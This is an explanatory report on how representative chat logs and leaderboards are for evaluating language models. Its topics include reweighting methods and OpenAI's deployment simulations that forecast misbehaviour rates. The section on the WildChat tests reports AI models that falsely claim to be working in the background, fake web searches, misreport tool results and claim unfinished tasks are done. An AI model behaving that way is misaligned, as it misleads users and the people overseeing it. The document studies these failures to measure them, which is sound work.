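Language seems to matter more than the type of task. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) compares rankings calculated from different parts of Arena's votes. Separate rankings for each language predicted the votes better than the overall ranking did, while separate rankings for each type of task predicted them about as poorly as the overall one. This is in some tension with the large differences between topics that Jung and colleagues found, though a few models can change rank substantially within a narrow topic without making most votes easier to predict. The mix of languages on the site has also changed. According to Singh and colleagues, Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so the overall ranking reflects a different group of users from one year to the next.

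The study with the best information about its users is HUMAINE, from the research-recruitment company Prolific. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to talk to two anonymous models at once, on any topic they liked, and say which was better. They then weighted the results to match census figures. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of this difference is due to chance, because each group has a limited number of votes, but chance should affect all three comparisons, so age probably has an effect of its own. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the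 same age groups.

These are large changes for a leaderboard, but each participant both wrote the prompts and judged the responses. Older people may have asked for things that Magistral does badly, or they may have asked for similar things and disliked its style. If an LLM judge does the marking, only the first explanation would make a benchmark built from young people's logs misleading. Having one judge score the conversations from every age group would help separate the two explanations.

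## Tests of public chat logs against ChatGPT's own traffic

Unlike outside researchers, OpenAI can test a public chat log against its production traffic, the conversations its live service handles. In 2026 its researchers had new models answer prompts from the public log WildChat, counted how often the models misbehaved, and compared those rates with the same models' rates in ChatGPT after release.

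Two publications report the results, and their figures differ. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tries it on WildChat with three models. A companion blog post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covers five models. Neither measures how helpful the answers were, so the results are only indirectly relevant to benchmarks of helpfulness.

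### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Pick a user's message at random from a log and keep the conversation up to and including that message.
2. Delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have a language model grade the reply for each kind of misbehaviour on a fixed list.

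The forecast for each kind of misbehaviour is the share of replies that show it. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and check the forecast against the results.

The paper's list has 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine, which OpenAI groups under misalignment, are mostly forms of dishonesty. In one, the model tells the user that it is working in the background when it isn't.

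The new model writes only one reply, so the simulation leaves out how the user would have responded to it. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. The earlier turns also contain the old model's replies, so in a long WildChat conversation GPT-5.4 has to continue from what GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote.

OpenAI designed the method for its own recent traffic. For example, the researchers forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour by replaying users' conversations with GPT-5.2. Using WildChat instead changes the source of the prompts but not the models or graders.

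Some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so the researchers measure errors as ratios:

error = the larger of (forecast / actual rate) and (actual rate / forecast)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, forecasts of 20 and 5 each have an error of 2.

### How close WildChat came

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last reply for 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. Forecasts of misbehaviour rates from these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of about 24 or 4, while an error of 1.75 means about 18 or 6. The WildChat forecasts were clearly worse, but closer than one might expect from a log that was about two years old and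 came from a free page on a site for developers.

Some of WildChat's error comes from the simulation rather than from its prompts. To measure how much, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and prompts were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation, for instance from a search tool that behaved differently. This kind of error accounted for most of the error in the worst forecasts. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 from recent traffic was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, so the forecast was off by a factor of 21. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

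Benchmark users usually care more about which of two models is better than about exact rates. Comparisons using WildChat identified the better model 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors must be random. Misbehaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 turns up about five times in a sample of this size, give or take two, and several of OpenAI's models differ by less than that margin.

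Sheahan and Carroll found a correlation of 0.65 between forecasts from WildChat and the actual rates, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. The correlation is easier to achieve because the rates span four orders of magnitude. Someone who knew only that models often make up facts and rarely write extremist propaganda would also make forecasts that correlate with the actual rates. Ranking the five models within each category is a harder test. The rankings from WildChat and from ChatGPT had an average correlation of 0.57, which is well above chance but leaves many models in the wrong order.

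The two publications compare as follows:

| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested on WildChat | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, GPT-5 and o3 |
| Categories of misbehaviour | 20 | 19 |
| Average error, misalignment categories | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| The same, with the model's reasoning hidden from the grader | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Comparing models | Right in 63.9% of comparisons | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |

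The fourth row matters to outside researchers because they normally can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning made the forecasts somewhat worse, although the difference could be due to chance.

WildChat did worst on agent-related misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll identified six such categories, including misreporting what a tool returned and claiming to have finished a task, and errors in these were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure can't come from the same kind of average as the 3.6 in the table. The six are among the post's eight misalignment categories, so if 3.6 is a plain average of all eight, the six can average no more than about 4.5. One category with a forecast close to zero might have produced the figure of 37.

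WildChat may still be a poor source for this kind of test. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. But the prompts may not be the only problem. For calculator hacking, one of the six categories, recent ChatGPT traffic also failed badly to match GPT-5.4's rate in real use. With GPT-5.1, WildChat's prompts produced calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use, even though they were written more than a year before that model existed.

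### Prompts chosen because older models failed

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also tests a more deliberate kind of selection. OpenAI has long used a set called Challenging Prompts, made up of prompts from production traffic that made earlier models misbehave. In the paper, the company says it uses them for launch decisions and for system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

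Williams and colleagues checked whether each method could predict if misbehaviour would become more or less common with the next model. They compared three successive releases in nine categories of prohibited content, which makes 27 comparisons:

| Change in the actual rate | Comparisons | Recent traffic, sampled uniformly | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 right (92%) | 7 right (54%) |
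| Smaller | 14 | 8 right (57%) | 9 right (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 right (74%) | 16 right (59%) |

Uniform sampling did much better on the large changes, which matter most when deciding whether to release a model. On the small changes, neither method was much better than guessing.

Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. A test that every model passes can't detect that a new model is worse, but this is a different weakness from predicting a change in the wrong direction. Without extremism, uniform sampling was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven of ten, which is too small a difference to support a strong conclusion.

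Challenging Prompts sometimes predicted the wrong direction of change. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate at which ChatGPT helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, but the failure rate in the same category on Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. A new model may handle ordinary requests more safely and still do worse on the unusual ones that older models failed on.

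The failure rates also differ greatly from those in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 produced prohibited sexual content involving minors on 8.7% of the relevant Challenging Prompts, more than 900 times its rate in ChatGPT (9.4 per 100,000 replies). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. The prompts remain useful for finding rare and serious failures, because OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

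Uniform sampling did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. The simulation was closer than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Many rates barely change from one model to the next, so a small average error is weaker evidence for the method than it first appears. Outside researchers can't use the baseline, though, because they don't know the previous model's rates.

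The researchers' forecasts of GPT-5.4's actual rates were also more accurate than those from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. They no longer treat this as a confirmed prediction, because they corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the results, and the correction narrowed the gap in accuracy.

OpenAI now publishes such forecasts with some new models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared simulations of the new model and GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would cancel. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation in the meantime. To test a forecast against production traffic, the company has to keep the method fixed until the traffic arrives.

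### Fifteen models from four companies

OpenAI cannot see its competitors' traffic, but it can send WildChat's prompts to their models. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies including OpenAI, to 10,000 prompts. Companies prohibit different content, so the researchers dropped their list of categories. They instead used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies for misalignment of any kind, and ranked the models by how often their replies were flagged.

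They then compared their ranking with one from Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic created and has since handed over to the non-profit Meridian Labs. Petri uses no logged prompts. One model, the auditor, acts out a scenario with the model under test and tries to draw out behaviour such as deception or help with misuse, and another model judges the transcript. The version described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 scenarios. Anthropic warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms because they depend on a "largely arbitrary" mix of scenarios. The Petri results came from *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). Leike works at Anthropic and calls automated auditing very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far.

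Eleven models appeared in both rankings, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some names in Leike's chart from release dates. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri results. WildChat's everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to the serious situations Petri simulates. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case the agreement is weak evidence of how models behave in dangerous situations. They don't know which explanation is right.

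Prompts from visitors to a free website and prompts from an auditor model put the 11 models in almost the same order, probably because some of the models differed greatly in safety. Leike describes large improvements during 2025 at several companies, and a much safer model will probably score better on most sets of prompts. Sheahan and Carroll's other test, which ranked five OpenAI models within single categories, gave a correlation of only 0.57. Those categories contained few cases, so some of the disagreement is noise. But the two results together suggest that WildChat is more reliable for telling clearly different models apart than for ranking similar ones.

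The judge is another source of doubt, because an OpenAI model may give higher grades to replies that follow OpenAI's rules. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. So the ranking doesn't depend on one particular judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

Agreement with Petri also does not show that WildChat can forecast how often Claude or Gemini misbehaves in real use. Only Anthropic and Google have the traffic needed to check that. WildChat and the ChatGPT traffic used as ground truth both consist of conversations with OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others.

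### What the comparison can separate

The traffic OpenAI used as ground truth is itself a selected sample. It came from about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers excluded users who did not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. People with sensitive requests seem especially likely to opt out or use a Temporary Chat. They may also have avoided WildChat, which asked for permission to publish their conversations. If so, WildChat would look more accurate in this comparison than against all of ChatGPT's traffic.

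WildChat's prompts are two to three years older than this traffic, from a time when people used ChatGPT for a different mix of tasks, and its users came through a separate free page instead of ChatGPT. The increase in average error from 1.75 to 2.44 reflects all such differences together. They could have partly cancelled out, so the effect of age or access alone could be larger than the increase. A cleaner test would replay ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which are as old as WildChat's but came from ChatGPT itself.

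Some separate evidence suggests that the age of chat logs matters. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of misbehaviour in a typical category varied more while one model was in service than it changed between that model and the next. They suggest sampling from the weeks just before a release. However, OpenAI also changed its hidden instructions to the models during those periods, so changes in users' prompts may not have caused all the variation.

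The evidence on access comes from Microsoft, where Hicke and Tomlinson used the same classifier to compare WildChat with Bing Copilot, the company's search-based chatbot. By late summer 2024, users wanted the chatbot to generate text in 55.3% of WildChat conversations but only 11.6% of Copilot conversations. Simple factual questions made up 16.6% of WildChat conversations and 49.2% of Copilot conversations. These figures come from nearly the same weeks, so the age of the data can't explain the differences.

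Some of the gap must come from the products, since people use a search engine to look things up. The Copilot sample was also mostly new users, because Hicke and Tomlinson had removed anyone who was active in the first three months of the year. WildChat's mix of tasks was closest to that of Copilot's most active users, which suggests WildChat's users were unusually experienced. Hicke and Tomlinson estimated how often the chatbots completed users' tasks, but they treat those estimates cautiously and did not test one model on prompts from both sources. Their study therefore can't show how much a benchmark score would change with the source of its prompts.

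A newer public log would be less dated but not necessarily more typical. OpenAI's researchers used the original WildChat release. The later release runs into 2025, but *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that a single automated agent produced more than 200,000 of that release's 3.2 million non-toxic conversations. A random sample of 100,000 would contain over 6,000 of the agent's conversations, enough to distort the estimated rate of any rare misbehaviour that its prompts provoked.

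Recent logs from a company's employees have a similar limitation. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the result is more useful for judging risks inside the company than for measuring safety among customers, because employees and customers use the model differently.

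None of these comparisons includes people who don't use chatbots, because they are missing from ChatGPT's traffic. Even a log that predicted every rate in that traffic perfectly wouldn't show how well the models would handle these people's requests. A log that reaches more of the public could even score worse. If some of WildChat's visitors lived in countries where ChatGPT isn't available and asked for different things, their prompts would make WildChat a worse match for ChatGPT's traffic, even though they would improve a benchmark meant to represent everyone.

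## Correcting the mix by reweighting

If a benchmark contains the right kinds of prompt in the wrong proportions, its builder can give some prompts more weight than others so that the mix matches the target population's. Pollsters make the same correction when too few young people answer a survey. The arithmetic is simple, but the method requires reliable figures for the population, and it helps only if the benchmark's prompts in each group are typical of that group in the population.

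### Matching one set of shares

The simplest method, post-stratification, sorts prompts into groups such as topics and gives every prompt in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the benchmark

A model's corrected score is the weighted average of its scores on the prompts. The builder needs a group label for every prompt and the population share of every group, measured with the same labels.

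The invented benchmark that ranked the wrong model first had 60% coding prompts and 40% advice prompts, while the population had 20% and 80%. Coding prompts therefore get a weight of 0.20/0.60 = 1/3, and advice prompts get 0.80/0.40 = 2. The corrected scores are

A: 0.60 × 1/3 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 2 × 0.60 = 0.66

B: 0.60 × 1/3 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 2 × 0.75 = 0.74

These equal the population scores, so B is back in front.

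The correction costs some precision, because the score now depends heavily on the 40% of prompts that count double. A standard formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish converts this loss into an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights here average 1, so the effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the mean squared weight. That mean is 0.60 × (1/3)² + 0.40 × 2² = 1.67, so 1,000 prompts carry as much information as 600 drawn at random from the population. Survey researchers call this mean the design effect. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) points out that at a design effect of 3, reweighting has used up two-thirds of the data collection budget.

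In this example, the loss of precision is worth accepting. With the standard deviation of 0.5 assumed earlier, reweighting changes the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the models from 0.06 ± 0.03 to −0.08 ± 0.04. Discarding coding prompts until the mix was right would leave only 500 prompts. Drawing 200 coding and 800 advice prompts in the first place would give the full precision of 1,000 prompts, provided the log has enough advice prompts.

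*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) recommends sampling from the target mix whenever it is known in advance. Hait replayed models' answers to the multiple-choice test MMLU and counted how many questions a running comparison needed to identify the better of two models. When the target weighted each subject by its share of MMLU's questions, sampling in those proportions instead of equally across subjects cut the median from 33,085 questions to 25,485. With a target that emphasised science, the same change saved no questions.

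### Matching several totals

A builder may know what share of the population's prompts concerns coding and what share is in English, but not what share is English prompts about coding. Raking needs only the separate totals. It starts with every weight at 1, takes topic and language in turn, and updates the weights:

new weight = old weight × category's population share / category's current weighted share

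It repeats the cycle until both sets of totals match. Here is an example in which the population has 20% coding prompts and 60% English prompts:

| | Share of benchmark | Share after raking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, English | 50% | 10.7% |
| Coding, other languages | 10% | 9.3% |
| Advice, English | 35% | 49.3% |
| Advice, other languages | 5% | 30.7% |

The first step corrects the topics but leaves other languages at 13.3% instead of 40%. Correcting the languages then moves coding to 21.5%, and a few more rounds bring both to their targets. The smallest group ends up with a weight of about 6, which reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 prompts to about 370.

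Raking keeps the benchmark's relationship between topic and language. In this benchmark, people who write in other languages ask about coding slightly more often than English speakers do. If they ask about it much less often than English speakers in the population, the totals for topic and language will match, but the four topic-language groups will still have the wrong sizes.

Sometimes no set of weights matches all the totals. In a test of methods for small surveys, *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) reports that raking failed to match the totals in 13.5% of samples of 50 people, about 1% of samples of 100, and almost none of 200 or more. Benchmarks are usually larger than these samples, but a builder who rakes on many traits can have the same problem.

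Matching the totals also doesn't guarantee a better estimate. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. How much weighting helped depended on how well those traits explained people's votes. Similarly, weighting by topic corrects the gap between two models only to the extent that the mix of topics skewed it.

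### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

A third method gives each prompt the weight

weight = 1 / probability that the prompt enters the benchmark

In the example, a coding prompt had a 0.06 chance of inclusion and an advice prompt 0.01. The weights are the inverses of these chances, about 16.7 and 100. They have the same one-to-six ratio as 1/3 and 2, so they give the same corrected scores.

Builders know these probabilities for any random sampling they do themselves. Suppose a log has 100 hard advice prompts and 900 easy ones, and the builder keeps all the hard ones and a random tenth of the easy ones. Giving the easy prompts a weight of 10 recovers the average for the whole log, and the 190 prompts have an effective sample size of 110. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar design for failures too rare to turn up in a random sample of conversations, in which the tester oversamples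 conversations likely to cause misbehaviour and then corrects for the oversampling. A filter that drops every easy prompt gives those prompts a probability of zero, so reweighting can't correct for their absence.

Nobody knows the probabilities for the earlier steps, such as signing up for the service or agreeing to share a chat. Researchers can estimate them by combining the log with a reference sample from the target population and fitting a model that uses traits recorded in both to predict which one each record came from. *RAILS* (2025) takes this approach with All of Us, an American health research programme that relies on volunteers. It estimates each volunteer's probability of taking part, then adjusts the resulting weights to match known totals, a step called raking. If the raking fails, it drops the traits it added last and tries again.

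To reweight a benchmark, its builder needs a reference sample of prompts. A builder who has a random sample of the population's prompts could use that sample as the benchmark, so reweighting makes more sense when the owner of a private log can release labels for a sample of prompts but not their text.

### When weights fail

A group with no prompts in the benchmark can't be given a weight, because the formula would divide by zero. A builder whose log contains no Urdu could merge Urdu with other languages, but would then be assuming that models handle Urdu as well as those languages. Having very few prompts from a group is almost as bad. If ten prompts out of 1,000 have to represent a fifth of the population, each gets a weight of 20, and the effective sample size falls to about 215. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which reweights one benchmark's prompts to predict scores on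 another, treats extreme weights as a warning that the first benchmark doesn't cover the second.

Weights can also make a score worse. If a filter has kept only hard prompts, weighting by topic leaves the difficulty skewed, and it may give more influence to the topic with the worst skew. Here are invented scores for one model:

| | All prompts in the population | Hard prompts kept by the filter |
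|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Advice | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Average at 60% coding, 40% advice | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Average at 20% coding, 80% advice | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The model's true score is 0.82. The unweighted benchmark gives 0.68, and correcting the topics moves it to 0.56, almost doubling the error.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) weights by difficulty instead. It rewrites test questions in different styles, and easier questions were more likely to survive the rewriting. The researchers measured each original question's difficulty by the tested models' average score, sorted the questions into ten groups, and weighted the surviving questions to match the original set's mix of difficulty. Someone building a benchmark from a chat log could do the same by testing models on a random sample of the unfiltered prompts, as long as the filter leaves some prompts at every level of difficulty.

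Reweighting requires an estimate of the population's true mix, and the most detailed figures usually come from another provider's log. For example, to match OpenAI's Signals data for September 2026, LMArena's programming prompts would get a weight of about 0.15 (4.6% divided by 30%). This treats the two technical categories as equivalent, which they aren't quite. With the Signals figure for July 2024, the weight would be three times as large. In either case, the result would describe ChatGPT's consumer customers, not the public.

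The weights also depend on how conversations are labeled. Rutgers University counted health conversations in two ways and got 10.2% and 22%, so using the higher figure instead of the lower one would more than double the weight on health prompts.

A builder who is unsure of the mix can report results for a range of mixes. In the coding and advice example, B leads at any coding share below about 43%, where the models tie, so the builder doesn't need to know whether the true share is 10% or 30%. With more topics, Hait shows that it is enough to check the most extreme plausible mixes, because a model that leads under each of them also leads under every blend of them. The results are still subject to sampling error and still assume that the prompts within each topic are typical.

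### What the public logs allow

The two main public logs differ in the information they provide for weighting. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, lists what each release records:

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes | Yes |
| Time of the conversation | No | Yes |
| User identifier | No | Hashed internet address |
| Settings that control the model's randomness | No | Yes |

A hashed address is a scrambled code that lets researchers link conversations from the same address without seeing the address. It identifies people imperfectly, because people in an office can share one address and one person can use several.

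Builders can weight either log by language, or by topic once they have labelled the prompts. With WildChat, they can also weight by date and country. They can also give each address equal influence by dividing each conversation's weight by the number of conversations from that address, which changes the target from typical conversations to typical users. Neither log records age, sex or occupation, so builders can't weight the prompts to match census figures for these traits.

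Accurate error bars also require addresses. The usual formula treats every conversation as independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Kireyev encountered this problem while studying whether people stop talking to a chatbot after it refuses a request. The study compared similar prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

Kireyev analyzed one group of 29,936 WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo that a moderation system had scored as potentially risky. They came from 10,130 addresses, and 76% came from an address that appeared more than once. A refusal seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to send another message (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 10.3). After Kireyev accounted for repeated users, the standard error grew by a factor of 6.55 and the interval widened to −5.9 to 22.2. The group is therefore only as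 informative as about 700 independent conversations. Much of the apparent effect came from persistent users who resubmitted refused requests. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different addresses, the estimate fell to 1.9 points.

This was the most extreme case, and in the other eight WildChat groups in the main analysis, the intervals widened by a factor of about 1.2 to 5. The figures also describe the effect of a refusal on users, not a benchmark score. Scores may depend less on who wrote the prompt, especially in a benchmark such as WildBench that takes one conversation per device. But anyone who samples WildChat without limiting the number of conversations per user should expect the ordinary error bar to be too narrow.

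Researchers can't make the same correction for LMSYS-Chat-1M, so Kireyev instead grouped nearly identical prompts and treated each group as a unit. On the GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations from WildChat, that method widened the interval by a factor of only 3.7, so it missed a large part of the dependence between conversations.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a simpler rule to keep automated prompts from dominating a WildChat sample. It groups prompts that share their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. The rule doesn't need user identifiers, but the limit of five is a judgement, not an estimate of how common such requests are in any population.

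### Whether weighting has changed rankings

Prolific's HUMAINE leaderboard weights people instead of prompts. Petrova and colleagues recruited participants in 22 overlapping groups of similar size, so small groups had more influence on the raw results than their numbers would justify. Their statistical model gives each chatbot a base skill and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. They then calculate

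population skill = base skill + (1/√3) × (average age adjustment + average ethnic adjustment + average political adjustment)

where each average weights the groups by their population shares. The factor 1/√3 keeps three adjustments on the same scale as one. The paper attributes the shares to census data, though neither the American nor the British census asks about party support, so the political shares must come from another source.

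Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the weighted ranking, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues don't publish an unweighted ranking, but the weights probably changed the ranking little. Age had the largest effect on ranks, but the base skill already gives the three age groups equal influence, and they are fairly similar in size in the population, so weighting them by size makes little difference. The ethnic groups differ much more in size, but they disagreed less about the models.

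HUMAINE's weights correct for who took part but not for what they asked. An LLM judge classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and 2.4% as technical assistance. That mix is very different from LMArena's, but it may not match the public's, because paid participants chose the topics for a study.

The model also adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, which assumes that each effect is the same whatever a person's other traits. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using how often people declared a tie. Combinations of two traits accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation between groups, beyond what the traits explained separately. Some combinations had very little data. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, provided 26 observations. Samples can be small even for a single trait. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reused HUMAINE's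 votes for 15 models. The largest ethnic group provided 14,266 votes, but the smallest provided 1,392, which is about 13 for each pair of models.

An earlier Prolific leaderboard shows why such studies need a statistical model. *How Prolific is building the world's most user-centered LLM leaderboard* (Gordon, 2025) explains that 514 Americans each tried six chatbots, and Prolific weighted their ratings by education, age, type of area, sex, politics and ethnicity. These categories make 864 possible combinations, so most had no participants. Prolific used the ratings to predict how people in each combination would respond, then averaged the predictions, weighting each by the number of Americans in that combination according to voter files.

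The method fills empty groups with a model's predictions, so its accuracy for those groups depends on the model. It also needs population counts, and Prolific excluded people who gave their ethnicity or gender as "Other" because it had too little population data on them. Prolific left scores for individual tasks unweighted because each pairing of a task and a chatbot had too few participants. The tasks came partly from studies of popular requests in WildChat, so a leaderboard weighted to represent American voters still relied partly on a chat log for its content.

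The clearest comparison of model rankings under different prompt weights uses an exam, MMLU. Hait recalculated the scores of 15 older models under three mixes of its 57 subjects: equal shares, shares based on the number of questions, and double weight for science and mathematics. The top model's score ranged from 0.776 to 0.797, but the order of all 15 models stayed the same. The top model beat the runner-up in every subject, so no subject weights could have reversed their order. Hait cautions that the three mixes were deliberately similar. Ailem and colleagues tried more varied weights on other benchmarks and saw models move by up to five places.

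Neither study weighted a chat-log benchmark to match a separately measured population. No published study appears to have done so and compared the rankings before and after. OpenAI has the data for such a test. Williams and colleagues drew WildChat conversations at random without adjusting them to match ChatGPT's mix of topics, and forecasts from these conversations were less accurate than forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. Repeating the forecasts with weights would show how much of the gap in accuracy comes from the mix of topics and how much from differences between the prompts within each topic.

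## Finding prompts outside one provider's logs

Weighting can't add a kind of request that never entered the log, so a benchmark builder who wants such requests has to look beyond that log. Some projects have pooled findings from more than one company, others have recruited people to write prompts, and a few have started from people's daily activities instead of what they type into a chatbot.

### Pooling several companies' logs

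Someone who never uses ChatGPT may use Claude, so two companies' logs together cover more people than either company's alone. Outside researchers rarely get to see even one company's logs. Transluce (2026), a research organisation, describes an exception in *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation*. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised findings about real conversations for a test of how models respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania.

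The test contains no logged prompts. Transluce simulated 157 users in more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions from eight companies, and automated judges scored 14 kinds of behaviour. The findings from the two companies helped make the simulated users more realistic and check them afterwards. This approach protects privacy because a company can describe how people talk without releasing their conversations, but the prompts are only as realistic as the description and the simulation.

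The usage findings cover only ChatGPT and Claude. Google DeepMind gave Transluce access to compare its chatbot app with its API, but the usage data doesn't include Gemini's users or people who don't confide in a chatbot. Many of the simulated users are deliberately difficult cases. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These rates are strong evidence of improvement on these cases, but they don't measure how often the problem occurs among OpenAI's or Anthropic's customers.

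Adding a second provider's log can make a benchmark's mix of tasks match the population's only if the population's share of each task lies between the shares in the two logs. In the invented example, coding makes up 60% of the benchmark and 20% of the population. Suppose the second log has 30% coding. Any blend of the two then has between 30% and 60%, so none can match the population. An even blend has 45%, and model A still leads on it by just under a point, although model B leads by 4.5 points on the second log alone and by 8 in the population.

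The builder also has to choose how much weight to give each company's logs. Counting every conversation equally lets the larger company's customers dominate, while counting every company equally gives each customer of a smaller company more influence than each customer of a larger one.

### Recruiting the people who write the prompts

Researchers who recruit people directly can influence who writes the prompts, or at least the conditions under which they write them. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on comparisons in the company's own chat application. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) presents a French government website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and choose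 the better answer.

| | PRISM | SEAL Showdown | compar:IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people take part | Paid, through Prolific | With a verified account | No account and no pay |
| Information about them | Detailed profiles | Age, education, continent, language | Almost none |
| Access to the data | Public | Scale keeps the preference data | Public after a privacy filter |

PRISM includes samples from the United States and Britain that match each country's census on basic traits. These samples include older people, whom chat logs mostly miss, and participants didn't have to be regular chatbot users. The samples still leave out people who don't join online panels, and the conversations are in English.

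Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for up to six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about a controversial subject. This suits a study of how people disagree, but the researchers set the kind of subject for most of the conversations. Even the conversations about anything have a weakness common to paid studies, because a participant with no question that day still has to think of one, and nothing in their life depends on the answer. This may partly explain why information seeking dominated the conversations on Prolific's HUMAINE leaderboard.

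SEAL Showdown avoids some of this artificiality. People use Scale AI's application to talk to whichever model they like, and it occasionally offers them a second, anonymous answer to compare with the first. They can decline before seeing either answer. The prompts therefore come from conversations people were already having. Scale classified 12.4% of them as coding, compared with about 30% for programming on LMArena, though the classifiers differ.

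Verification stops one person from voting through several accounts, but it doesn't make the users typical. According to Scale, 88.6% have a college degree and only 5.1% stopped at high school or earlier. The median age is 31, and 7.4% are 55 or over. Almost a third of the users come from Asia and 8.6% from Africa, a wider geographical spread than a census-matched sample of one country could give.

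One of Scale's results shows how much the prompt mix can affect a ranking. Scale ranked several Claude models with and without extended thinking, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to raise their ranking. Claude Opus 4 was third without extended thinking and eighth with it, though an adjustment for slow loading contributed to the difference. A benchmark that kept only the difficult prompts could easily have favoured the thinking versions.

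Scale AI has promised not to give outsiders the preference data behind the rankings, or closely similar data less than 60 days old. This makes it harder for a company to train on the test, which Singh and colleagues feared companies could do with Chatbot Arena. It also prevents other researchers from checking the prompts or building a benchmark from them.

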